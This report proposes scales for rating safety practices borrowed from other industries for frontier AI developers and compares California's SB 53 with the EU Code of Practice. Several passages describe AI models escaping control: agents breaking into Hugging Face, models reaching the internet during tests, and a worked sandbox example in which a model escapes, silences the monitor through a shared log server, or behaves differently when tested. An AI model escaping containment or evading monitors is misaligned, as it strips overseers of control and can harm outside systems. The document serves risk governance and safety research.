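# Scoring safety-management practices borrowed from other industries for frontier AI developers

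## The five practices and what frontier AI developers do now

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Researchers and governments have urged these companies to manage the dangers of their models the way airlines, nuclear plants, oil companies, banks and hospitals manage theirs. The proposals include safety cases, three lines of defense, independent safety boards, near-miss reporting and safety-culture surveys. Each practice takes staff, money and management attention, so somebody has to decide which to adopt first and how fully.

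### Who has to choose, and why they cannot wait

Inside a company, the risk office usually makes the decision. A regulator has to decide which practices to make compulsory, and a funder has to decide which ones to pay researchers to develop or test. California's agencies faced the regulator's decision in autumn 2026. Alarm over AI systems acting outside their developers' control led Governor Gavin Newsom to order new safety rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The September 18 order covered mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The agencies had two months to produce recommendations.

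Two months is far too short to find out whether any of these practices prevents accidents, and even two decades might not be enough, because the obvious test is to compare accident rates with and without a practice, and there are very few companies to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with a published safety policy. The experts who drafted the European Union's rules for the most capable models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under them, according to their statement, reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

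A hypothetical example shows how badly this limits the comparison. Suppose that six companies adopt a practice and six do not, and that the practice cuts each company's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. After five years, there is about a 40% chance that neither group has had a catastrophe. A conventional statistical test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need roughly 2,350 company-years in each group, which would take nearly 400 years. Smaller mishaps are more common and can provide useful evidence sooner, but only if they share causes with catastrophes.

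The models also change while the evidence is being gathered. The EU rules call for a new risk report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, unless the company will release a more capable model within a month. Findings about one model may be of little use in assessing its successor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to this pace of change, and notes that most risk-management standards for AI predate general-purpose models. It also warns that emerging safety practices at frontier developers often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. A practice that works on an oil platform may therefore need substantial changes before it suits AI development. Without proof, whoever chooses the practices has to judge each one by its cost, how easily a company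 could drop it, whether its mechanism (the chain of steps by which it is supposed to prevent accidents) is plausible, and how it has performed in other fields.

### The five practices

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry used safety cases early, and British regulators extended them to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Safety cases require operators to work out how their own installation might kill people and to defend the result, which the earlier detailed rules did not.

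The three lines of defense model divides risk work among three groups. The first line is the people who take risks, the second is a separate function that challenges them, and the third is internal audit, which checks both. Banks adopted the model because a trading desk that profits from a risk is a poor judge of its size, and because some risks had no clear owner.

An independent safety board sits outside the management chain. Oversight boards, which nuclear operators have used, review safety decisions as a company makes them. Investigation boards look for the causes of accidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American aviation. Both are meant to address the worry that managers with schedules to keep, or regulators whose own rules may have failed, might judge themselves too leniently.

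Near-miss reporting collects accounts of events that could have caused serious harm but did not, while incident reporting covers unintended events that caused harm or breached a safeguard. Aviation had too few crashes to learn from quickly, and pilots who feared punishment kept quiet about their mistakes. NASA has therefore run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, separate from the agency that disciplines pilots.

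A safety-culture survey asks staff how their workplace treats safety. The term "safety culture" spread through the nuclear industry after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and oil companies and hospitals later adopted such surveys. An inspector can check equipment and paperwork but will easily miss an employee who knows of a hazard and thinks it unwise to mention it.

### What a developer already has

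Some AI companies already publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, but METR found only twelve published frameworks as of December 2025.

A typical framework sets thresholds for capabilities that would make severe harm more likely, such as helping a person with basic training build a biological weapon. The company tests its models for these capabilities, and a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" threshold, which also requires them during development.

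The twelve frameworks differ more than this outline suggests. All twelve cover safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. A test that fails to do this can make a dangerous model look harmless.

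Most large developers also have an internal group that reviews the test results, with executives and a board of directors above it. These arrangements vary between companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, names several internal councils at Google that review and approve plans for responding to dangerous capabilities. Another company left the release decision to a "leadership team" without making clear who was on it. A third company identified no oversight body in its framework, and the institute could find no public framework for three others.

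The borrowed practices would fit into this system at different points. Engineers who train and test a model are the first to see a safeguard fail or almost fail, and near-miss reporting would give them a way to report it. After testing, executives decide whether to release the model based on a large set of results. A safety case, which OpenAI began to use in 2026, would organize those results into an argument that executives could reject if it was weak.

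If one safety group both designs the safeguards and judges whether they suffice, the three lines of defense model would assign those tasks to separate first and second lines and add auditors to check both. An oversight board would sit beside or above the directors, while an investigation board would probably serve the whole industry from outside the companies. Surveys, which aren't tied to any particular decision, would measure whether people in all of these roles feel able to object.

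### What the law requires in late 2026

One of the two most important documents is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, holds its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that are also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

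The second document is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), sets out ten commitments for providers of the most capable models. The Code covers "systemic risks", including help with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not list Meta or NVIDIA as signatories of the safety chapter, but it lists seven of METR's twelve developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

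| Practice | SB 53, from the text in AGORA | EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | No duty. Large developers publish summaries of risk assessments by the time of release | Written justification that risks are acceptable (Measure 7.2) |
| Three lines of defense | No duty. The framework describes "internal governance practices" | Four responsibilities that closely match the model (8.1) |
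| Independent safety board | No duty. The framework describes the use of outside assessors | A board committee or an independent body oversees risk; no investigation board (8.1) |
| Near-miss reporting | No general duty. Critical safety incidents go to the state within 15 days | Near misses can trigger internal reviews; the reporting duty covers serious incidents (1.3, 7.6, 9) |
| Safety-culture survey | No duty. Large developers provide an anonymous channel for staff concerns | Anonymous surveys are one example of an indicator of healthy culture (8.3) |

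Measure 7.2 is the part of the Code closest to a safety case. It requires signatories to explain in detail why a model's risks are acceptable, how much safety margin they have allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. The measure doesn't specify the form of the argument, so a company could comply with a long narrative in which readers struggle to trace any claim to its evidence. SB 53 requires less than the Code, since a large developer must summarize its assessments and their results but need not argue that the model is safe enough.

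The Code is more exact about three lines of defense. Heads of research or product own the risk. A different executive, who is not allowed to run those businesses, supports and monitors their work. An assurance function, backed by internal audit, reports to the oversight body. Companies may adapt the arrangement to their size and structure, but those that follow the detailed version are presumed to comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a guide to reading these provisions, connects them to best practice in other safety-critical industries and treats the division of responsibilities as the part that most needs clarification.

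Neither text requires a board independent of the company, and a committee of the company's own directors satisfies the Code. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Two newer California laws deal with auditors, but Moses notes that neither requires developers to be audited.

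The gap is widest for near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Companies use near misses in their search for risks, and a near miss can require a company to reassess its framework or update its report on a model. A company may also include near-miss data when it reports a serious incident. The first report of a serious incident is due within two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident, with the two-day deadline applying to disruption of critical infrastructure. But the Code does not require a company to report a near miss alone to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models.

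Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require injury, death or other actual harm. The fourth can cover events that caused no harm, but only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

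The Code mentions surveys only as an example. One of its seven signs of a healthy risk culture is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, aware of the channels for doing so and familiar with the company's framework. SB 53 focuses on the reporting channel. An employee who works on critical safety risks can report a danger anonymously, the company must send monthly updates on its investigation, and directors normally see the reports every quarter. The channel helps employees who have already decided to speak, but the company can't use it to learn about those who stay silent.

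Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter, signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

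California's penalties are smaller, at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. But a large developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own published framework, so if it writes near-miss reporting or an oversight board into that framework, the voluntary practice becomes a legal duty. The developer can still change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

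## Setting the scales for cost, reversibility, mechanism and evidence

The easiest way to choose among the five practices, asking experts which ones AI companies should adopt, may not narrow the list, because experts favored nearly everything in an earlier survey. In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, sent 50 proposed practices to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). The 51 who replied rated the proposals from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All 50 had a positive average, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement.

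The wording made agreement easy. One statement, given in full in GovAI's summary of the survey (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*), was that companies should have a chief risk officer, "a senior executive who is responsible for risk management". It didn't specify what the officer could veto or what the company would give up to fund the post. Schuett and colleagues suspected that such abstract wording raised agreement, and they did not ask respondents for their reasons. Half of the respondents finished in 11 minutes or less, so those among them who answered all 50 statements spent at most about 13 seconds on each, on average.

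The average scores also differ little between practices. Reporting accidents and near misses scored 1.7, a board risk committee and a chief risk officer 1.4 each, and an internal audit team 1.3. Safety cases and safety-culture surveys were not on the list. Respondents suggested another 50 practices, which doesn't help a company with the budget for only three decide which to adopt. The survey is best read as a record of which ideas had few opponents in 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework.

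A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), did force a choice by asking 76 experts to rate 27 measures and then pick the ten that would work best together. Almost two-thirds picked outside audits of models before release. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that incident reporting, which included near misses, would be effective. The survey grouped internal audit, chief risk officers, board committees and ethics boards into a single item, so readers can't tell whether the experts preferred three lines of defense or an oversight board.

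Sharing safety cases with a regulator scored relatively low. But the paper's list of measures describes that item with text that belongs to another, about disclosing how a company makes high-stakes decisions. If the respondents saw the same text, their answers are weak evidence of what they think about safety cases. Safety-culture surveys were again missing.

Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator, and the study did not fully consider costs. Those assumptions exclude most of what a risk office has to worry about. A larger and more recent poll, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drew on 272 experts, who ranked risks rather than practices. Expert opinion is still useful, but it can't replace a separate assessment of what each practice costs and whether it works.

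### Four scales and their anchors

A rating from 1 to 5 means little unless raters agree on what each number means, so the scales need anchors, which are descriptions that define points on a scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a precedent for this approach and graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies against written criteria. The median grade for identifying risks was 16%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 47%. These grades show how much a framework leaves out, but even a complete framework might not prevent any harm.

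The scales below are a proposal based on judgment, and nobody has validated them. On all four, 5 is the most favorable score, so a cheap practice scores high on cost.

| Scale | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Delays model releases by months | Takes five to ten full-time posts, or delays releases by a week or two | Takes less than one full-time post and delays nothing |
| Reversibility | A law or the company's charter fixes it in place | The company can end it within a year, but needs board approval or a public justification | A manager can stop it within a quarter |
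| Mechanism | Observers have seen a necessary link fail at AI developers | Every link is plausible, but nobody has observed the most doubtful one at an AI developer | Observers have seen every link work at AI developers |
| Evidence | Other industries use it and experts favor it, but nobody has measured its effect on accidents | Uncontrolled studies in one industry found fewer accidents or injuries | Controlled studies in several industries found fewer accidents or injuries |

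Scores of 2 and 4 are for cases that fall between two anchors. For example, a practice would get a 2 for evidence if its studies measured only staff attitudes or the number of reports filed. Large studies that found no benefit should lower the score, even if they were well designed, because the scale measures how strongly the research supports the practice, not how much research exists.

The cost score has to include everyone's time. If a company with 2,000 employees introduces a weekly 15-minute form, the safety team might need only half a post to run it, but the employees would spend 500 hours a week filling it in, the equivalent of more than 12 full-time posts. If staff time and delay point to different scores, the lower one should count, since a practice that needs no staff can still hold up a release for months.

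Practices that are easy to reverse score higher because a mistake matters less if the company can undo it next quarter. The score depends on the legal setting as much as on the practice. Under SB 53, for example, a practice becomes harder to reverse once a developer writes it into its published framework, so its score moves from 5 toward 3. Some regulators will prefer practices that companies can't drop, and they can give this scale less weight when they combine the scores.

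A mechanism fails if any of its steps fails. For example, an engineer has to notice a hazard and report it to someone who reads the report and can change a decision. The score should therefore reflect the weakest step rather than the average. Nobody can directly observe a changed decision preventing a catastrophe, so a 5 requires observation only of the steps up to the changed decision or the repaired safeguard.

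### How to rate a practice

Raters should first write down the exact version of the practice they are rating: who does what, how often, who sees the result and what happens if someone refuses. "Near-miss reporting" could mean an internal mailbox that one person reads once a week, or a legal duty to notify a regulator within days. The mailbox might score 5 for both cost and reversibility, while the legal duty would score 1 for reversibility. People who disagree about whether near-miss reporting is expensive may have different versions in mind.

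Each rater then scores the practice alone and writes a sentence or two of reasons for each score. If the group talks first, raters tend to adopt the most senior person's score. When two scores differ by two points or more, the raters should find out why. If they understood the version differently, they need to rewrite the description and score again. If they interpreted the same evidence differently, they should leave the disagreement in the record.

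Each rating needs a range as well as a best guess. A rating of "3 (2–4)" means that 3 is the most likely score and that a careful person could defend anything from 2 to 4. People tend to underestimate how far others would disagree, so someone rating alone should use wide ranges. The ranges can also be used later to test whether reasonable changes in the scores would alter a ranking.

The last rule is to score mechanism and evidence separately, and the simplest way is to ask where each observation comes from. Observations of how AI developers work count toward mechanism, and accident outcomes in other industries count toward evidence. For example, nurses signing a safety form without reading it may explain a disappointing hospital study and lower the evidence score, but this should not lower the mechanism score until someone sees AI engineers doing the same.

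This rule discards some information. Nurses and engineers are both busy and dislike forms, so a result from a hospital may also apply to engineers. Without the rule, though, a single hospital study would count twice in a practice's score, whether its result was favorable or unfavorable.

### Calibrating the evidence scale on the surgical checklist

The surgical safety checklist is a good test of the evidence scale because it is a simple management practice with large studies behind it, and the best-known studies disagree. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics, and others make people talk to each other, such as having everyone give their name and role.

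*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Introducing the checklist took each hospital between a week and a month and cost little. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide program for the checklist within weeks of publication.

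Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals across the province to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption in 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

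The small size of the first study is part of the explanation. Its percentages imply about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after, whereas the Ontario study covered well over a thousand deaths. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the places most like Ontario, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either. Urbach and colleagues' estimate for Ontario is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so it does not prove that the checklist does nothing. But if Ontario's death rate had fallen as steeply as in the eight hospitals, it would have dropped to about 0.38%, and a study of this size would have detected the drop.

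The two studies also tested different things under the same name. Each of the eight hospitals had a local investigator who led the project, support from the administration, a full-time data collector and information about its own weak points. Ontario required hospitals to report a percentage but didn't require team training or standardize how they introduced the checklist, though almost all of them offered some kind of education or special program.

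The Ontario hospitals reported at least 98% compliance with the checklist after June 2010. The Hospitalist's report on the study questioned such figures in its title, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In the eight hospitals, where data collectors or surgical teams recorded six specific safety steps for each patient, teams completed all six for only 57% of patients even after the checklist was introduced. Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in just 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients with complete checklists, although teams may not have had time to finish the checklist for the sickest patients.

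The evidence that training makes the difference is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American program that combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths in that program went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Haynes and colleagues were unsure why their own patients did better. At one of their hospitals, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, although the share of patients who received all six measured steps stayed at 94%. Perhaps the conversations mattered more than the steps, or people worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied.

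Later research tends to favor the checklist but is not conclusive. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths in Scotland fell by 36.6% in relative terms after hospitals adopted the checklist, with no similar improvement among patients who had no surgery. But the checklist was only one part of a national safety program. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three meta-analyses that all found fewer deaths and complications. Most of the underlying studies were observational, however, and he rated confidence in the results as critically low.

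A checklist with local leadership and training gets 3 (2–4) on the evidence scale. Several studies found fewer deaths, but they were all in one industry and most lacked good controls. A checklist that a government imposes by requiring hospitals to report compliance gets 2 (1–3), because the best test of that version found no clear benefit. A rater who had seen only the 2009 study might have given both versions a 4.

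A regulator can't assume that a mandate will reproduce the results of enthusiastic volunteers, so the voluntary and compulsory versions of a borrowed practice need separate ratings. High reported compliance counts as adoption, which scores a 1. One company's success story deserves little weight, because the improvement could be due to chance. After adopting the checklist, six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Any of the six could have published its result as a success, but chance alone would produce about five significant changes in either direction among 101 hospitals.

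Very few management practices have been studied as much as the checklist. Anyone who gives a borrowed practice more than a 3 for evidence should be able to say what evidence that practice has that the checklist lacks.

### Safety clutter and the reversibility score

Research on workplace safety suggests that companies seldom drop a practice they adopted on weak evidence, even if it disappoints. Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. They identified three ways it builds up. Organizations duplicate activities that serve the same purpose, apply rules to people who don't need them, and specify simple precautions in too much detail.

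Clutter persists because adding a safety task is easier than removing one. An accident or an outside demand can prompt people to add a task, but hardly anything prompts them to remove one. Managers are probably also deterred by the risk of blame, since abolishing a useless form saves everyone a few minutes but leaves the manager at fault in others' eyes if an accident follows.

In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) looked for such clutter on 11 construction sites and in three discussion groups with experienced safety staff. One worker described three consecutive meetings that began at 6:25 and delayed the job until 9:25. A work permit needed signatures from four departments, though only one had relevant oversight. Another participant received a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read, and thought that people kept filing them because management wanted the numbers.

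Raheemy and colleagues did not measure accidents, so their examples show what experienced people consider useless, and those people can be wrong. Raheemy and colleagues also found that the same activity can be valuable on one site and clutter on another, depending on how people carry it out, which is another reason to rate an exact version of a practice. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, go further and argue that safety activities are primarily a performance, which may or may not also prevent injuries.

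The reversibility score should therefore reflect whether anyone is likely to stop the practice, as well as whether anyone is allowed to. A survey or reporting form should get a 5 only if the written version includes an end date or a scheduled review at which a named person must decide whether to continue. Without either, a 4 is more realistic, with a range down to 3, even though no law protects the practice and a manager could cancel it tomorrow.

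AI companies do drop some safety measures, however. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier commitments. Clutter could still accumulate if the practices that companies drop differ in kind from those that pile up. Executives have a strong reason to drop a promise that could delay a profitable model, but nobody has much reason to remove a form that takes each employee ten minutes. If so, companies will tend to keep harmless routines and lose the practices that constrain them, whether or not those practices work.

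An end date would make the second problem worse, because a company could let an inconvenient practice lapse without defending the decision. The written version of any practice that can delay a release should therefore also name who decides at the review, and that person should not be the executive responsible for the release.

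## Scoring safety cases

A company can call almost any safety document a safety case, so a rating needs an exact definition. In the version rated here, the team in charge of a frontier training run writes a case before the run starts or resumes, and again before the company releases the model. Several reviewers who did not write the case examine it, and any of them can block the run or the release. The case lists the discoveries that would invalidate it, and work stops if anyone makes one of them. Nobody outside the company has to approve anything. Once a year, a named person who is not responsible for releases decides whether to keep the requirement.

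### Building a small safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a University of York critique of AI safety cases. A safety case covers only the use it specifies. This matters for AI because a model that can do no harm on a sealed network may be dangerous once it has a web browser.

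Suppose a company wants to continue a reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The model works inside a sandbox, a group of computers the company has cut off from the internet.

A safety case starts with a claim, which should be specific enough that people can say what would prove it wrong. For example, "the model will not damage, or copy itself to, any computer outside the sandbox during the next 30 days of training" is a better claim than "the model is safe."

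The next part is the argument, which gives the reasons to believe the claim. Here, the first step is that the sandbox has no usable route to the internet. The second is that if the model finds one anyway, a monitor will detect this and halt the run before the model can do harm.

Each step then needs evidence. For the first, engineers supply a map of the sandbox's network connections and the results of 300 break-out attempts by a red team, a group that attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses. All 300 attempts failed. For the second, they supply the results of 300 staged escapes, all of which the monitor caught.

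Finally, reviewers try to write a rebuttal, which explains how the claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate. One reviewer notices that the sandbox sends its logs to a shared server with an internet connection. The map omits this connection because another department runs the server, and the red team worked from the map. The company can cut the connection and test again, make a weaker claim, or stop the run.

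Weak safety cases often skip the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI template that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. In the sandbox example, a reader of such a case would see 300 failed break-outs and have little reason to ask which connections the red team knew about.

### What 300 clean tests can support

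If break-out attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, 300 failures out of 300 attempts put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, with 95% confidence. At a success rate of 1%, the probability that all 300 attempts fail is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it is lower still. When every attempt fails, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the red team would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. For one in a million, it would need about three million.

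The true rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but these tests can't rule out 1%. If the model tried to escape a million times during training, a 1% success rate would mean 10,000 escapes.

Several ordinary problems weaken the bound. If the red team used 30 basic attacks with ten small variations of each, and the variations succeed or fail together, it effectively ran 30 trials, and the bound rises to almost 10%. If graders would miss half of all successes, the bound doubles to 2%. If one attack succeeds and the engineers fix the hole, rerunning the same 300 attacks without a success shows only that the sandbox now withstands those attacks. The engineers would need 300 new attacks to claim the 1% bound again.

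The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the test. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and another month of training may give it skills that the red team lacked. Running more trials under the same conditions would not fix either problem.

If the sandbox fails at most 1% of the time, the monitor misses at most 1% of escapes, and the two fail for unrelated reasons, then at most one attempt in 10,000 ends in an uncaught escape. But the failures are related if the monitor sends its alarms through the shared log server, because a model that takes over the server can escape and silence the alarm at the same time. Someone has to find that connection by thinking about the design, so the argument and the rebuttal matter as much as the test results.

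### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

The offshore safety case came out of a disaster in which nobody had brought together what different people knew. In July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Two neighboring platforms kept pumping oil and gas toward the fire, partly because their managers hesitated to shut down production without approval. After a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, British law required operators to submit a safety case for each installation and barred them from running it unless the regulator accepted the case.

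Leaks of oil and gas are far more common than explosions, so they would be the natural way to test whether this worked. But the regulator's detailed database of leaks, which also came out of the Cullen inquiry, starts in October 1992, only eight months before the safety case regulations took effect at the end of May 1993. Leaks became less common over the next two decades, which is encouraging, but nobody can say how much of the decline came from the safety cases. Britain had already moved offshore safety to a new regulator in 1991, operators had responded to the disaster with better shutdown valves and tighter maintenance permits, and the industry later ran campaigns specifically against leaks. Every British platform needed a safety case, so there was no comparison group.

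The best-known failure involved Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol plane. It took off on September 2, 2006 for a mission over Afghanistan with 14 people on board, as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* (2016) recounts. Eleven minutes after the plane refueled in the air, the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. All 14 died. The fire most likely started when fuel reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

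The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely finished a safety case for the plane two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", without making this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. An outside adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without having read BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed the plane was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years.

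Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. He did not reject the method, although critics of safety cases often cite the accident. The accident shows most clearly that a reviewer who doesn't read the case provides no protection, even if the reviewer works for another organization.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. On this view, even careful, honest and skilled people will miss hazards because of what they have been asked to show. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead, and she noted that little research had tested whether safety cases work.

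Defenders of safety cases mostly accepted that the bias is real. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that reviewers should counter it by actively looking for ways to defeat each step of the argument. Haddon-Cave had proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to make the people writing them think about danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

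The replies show how a company could reduce the bias, but not that reviewers usually succeed in doing so. In a NASA-funded study, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 publications, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. (An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can also address other properties, such as security.) Although safety cases had been in use for half a century, most of the evidence was still practitioners' experience and reasoning, rather than accident rates for similar systems with and without a case.

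### OpenAI's guidelines and its pauses

OpenAI turned to safety cases after losing control of its own models. Months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule.

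In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A safety case that relied on the August improvements would probably have needed rewriting within weeks.

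On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that nobody predicted.

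*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes in detail a procedure close to the version rated here. The training team's safety case has to cover how the team trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them has a veto. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A discovery that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

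The dissent report responds directly to Leveson by giving one person the job of showing that the run is unsafe. It can work only if that person feels free to write it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside the company's norms and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They were defending themselves, and their letter doesn't show how many colleagues felt that way. But fear would damage a dissent report more than most other documents, because readers can't tell whether the writer held back or looked honestly and found nothing.

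In November, OpenAI described safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a run stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to OpenAI and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That figure would be useful evidence in a safety case, but the case would also have to show how long the company needs to notice a problem before it gives the order.

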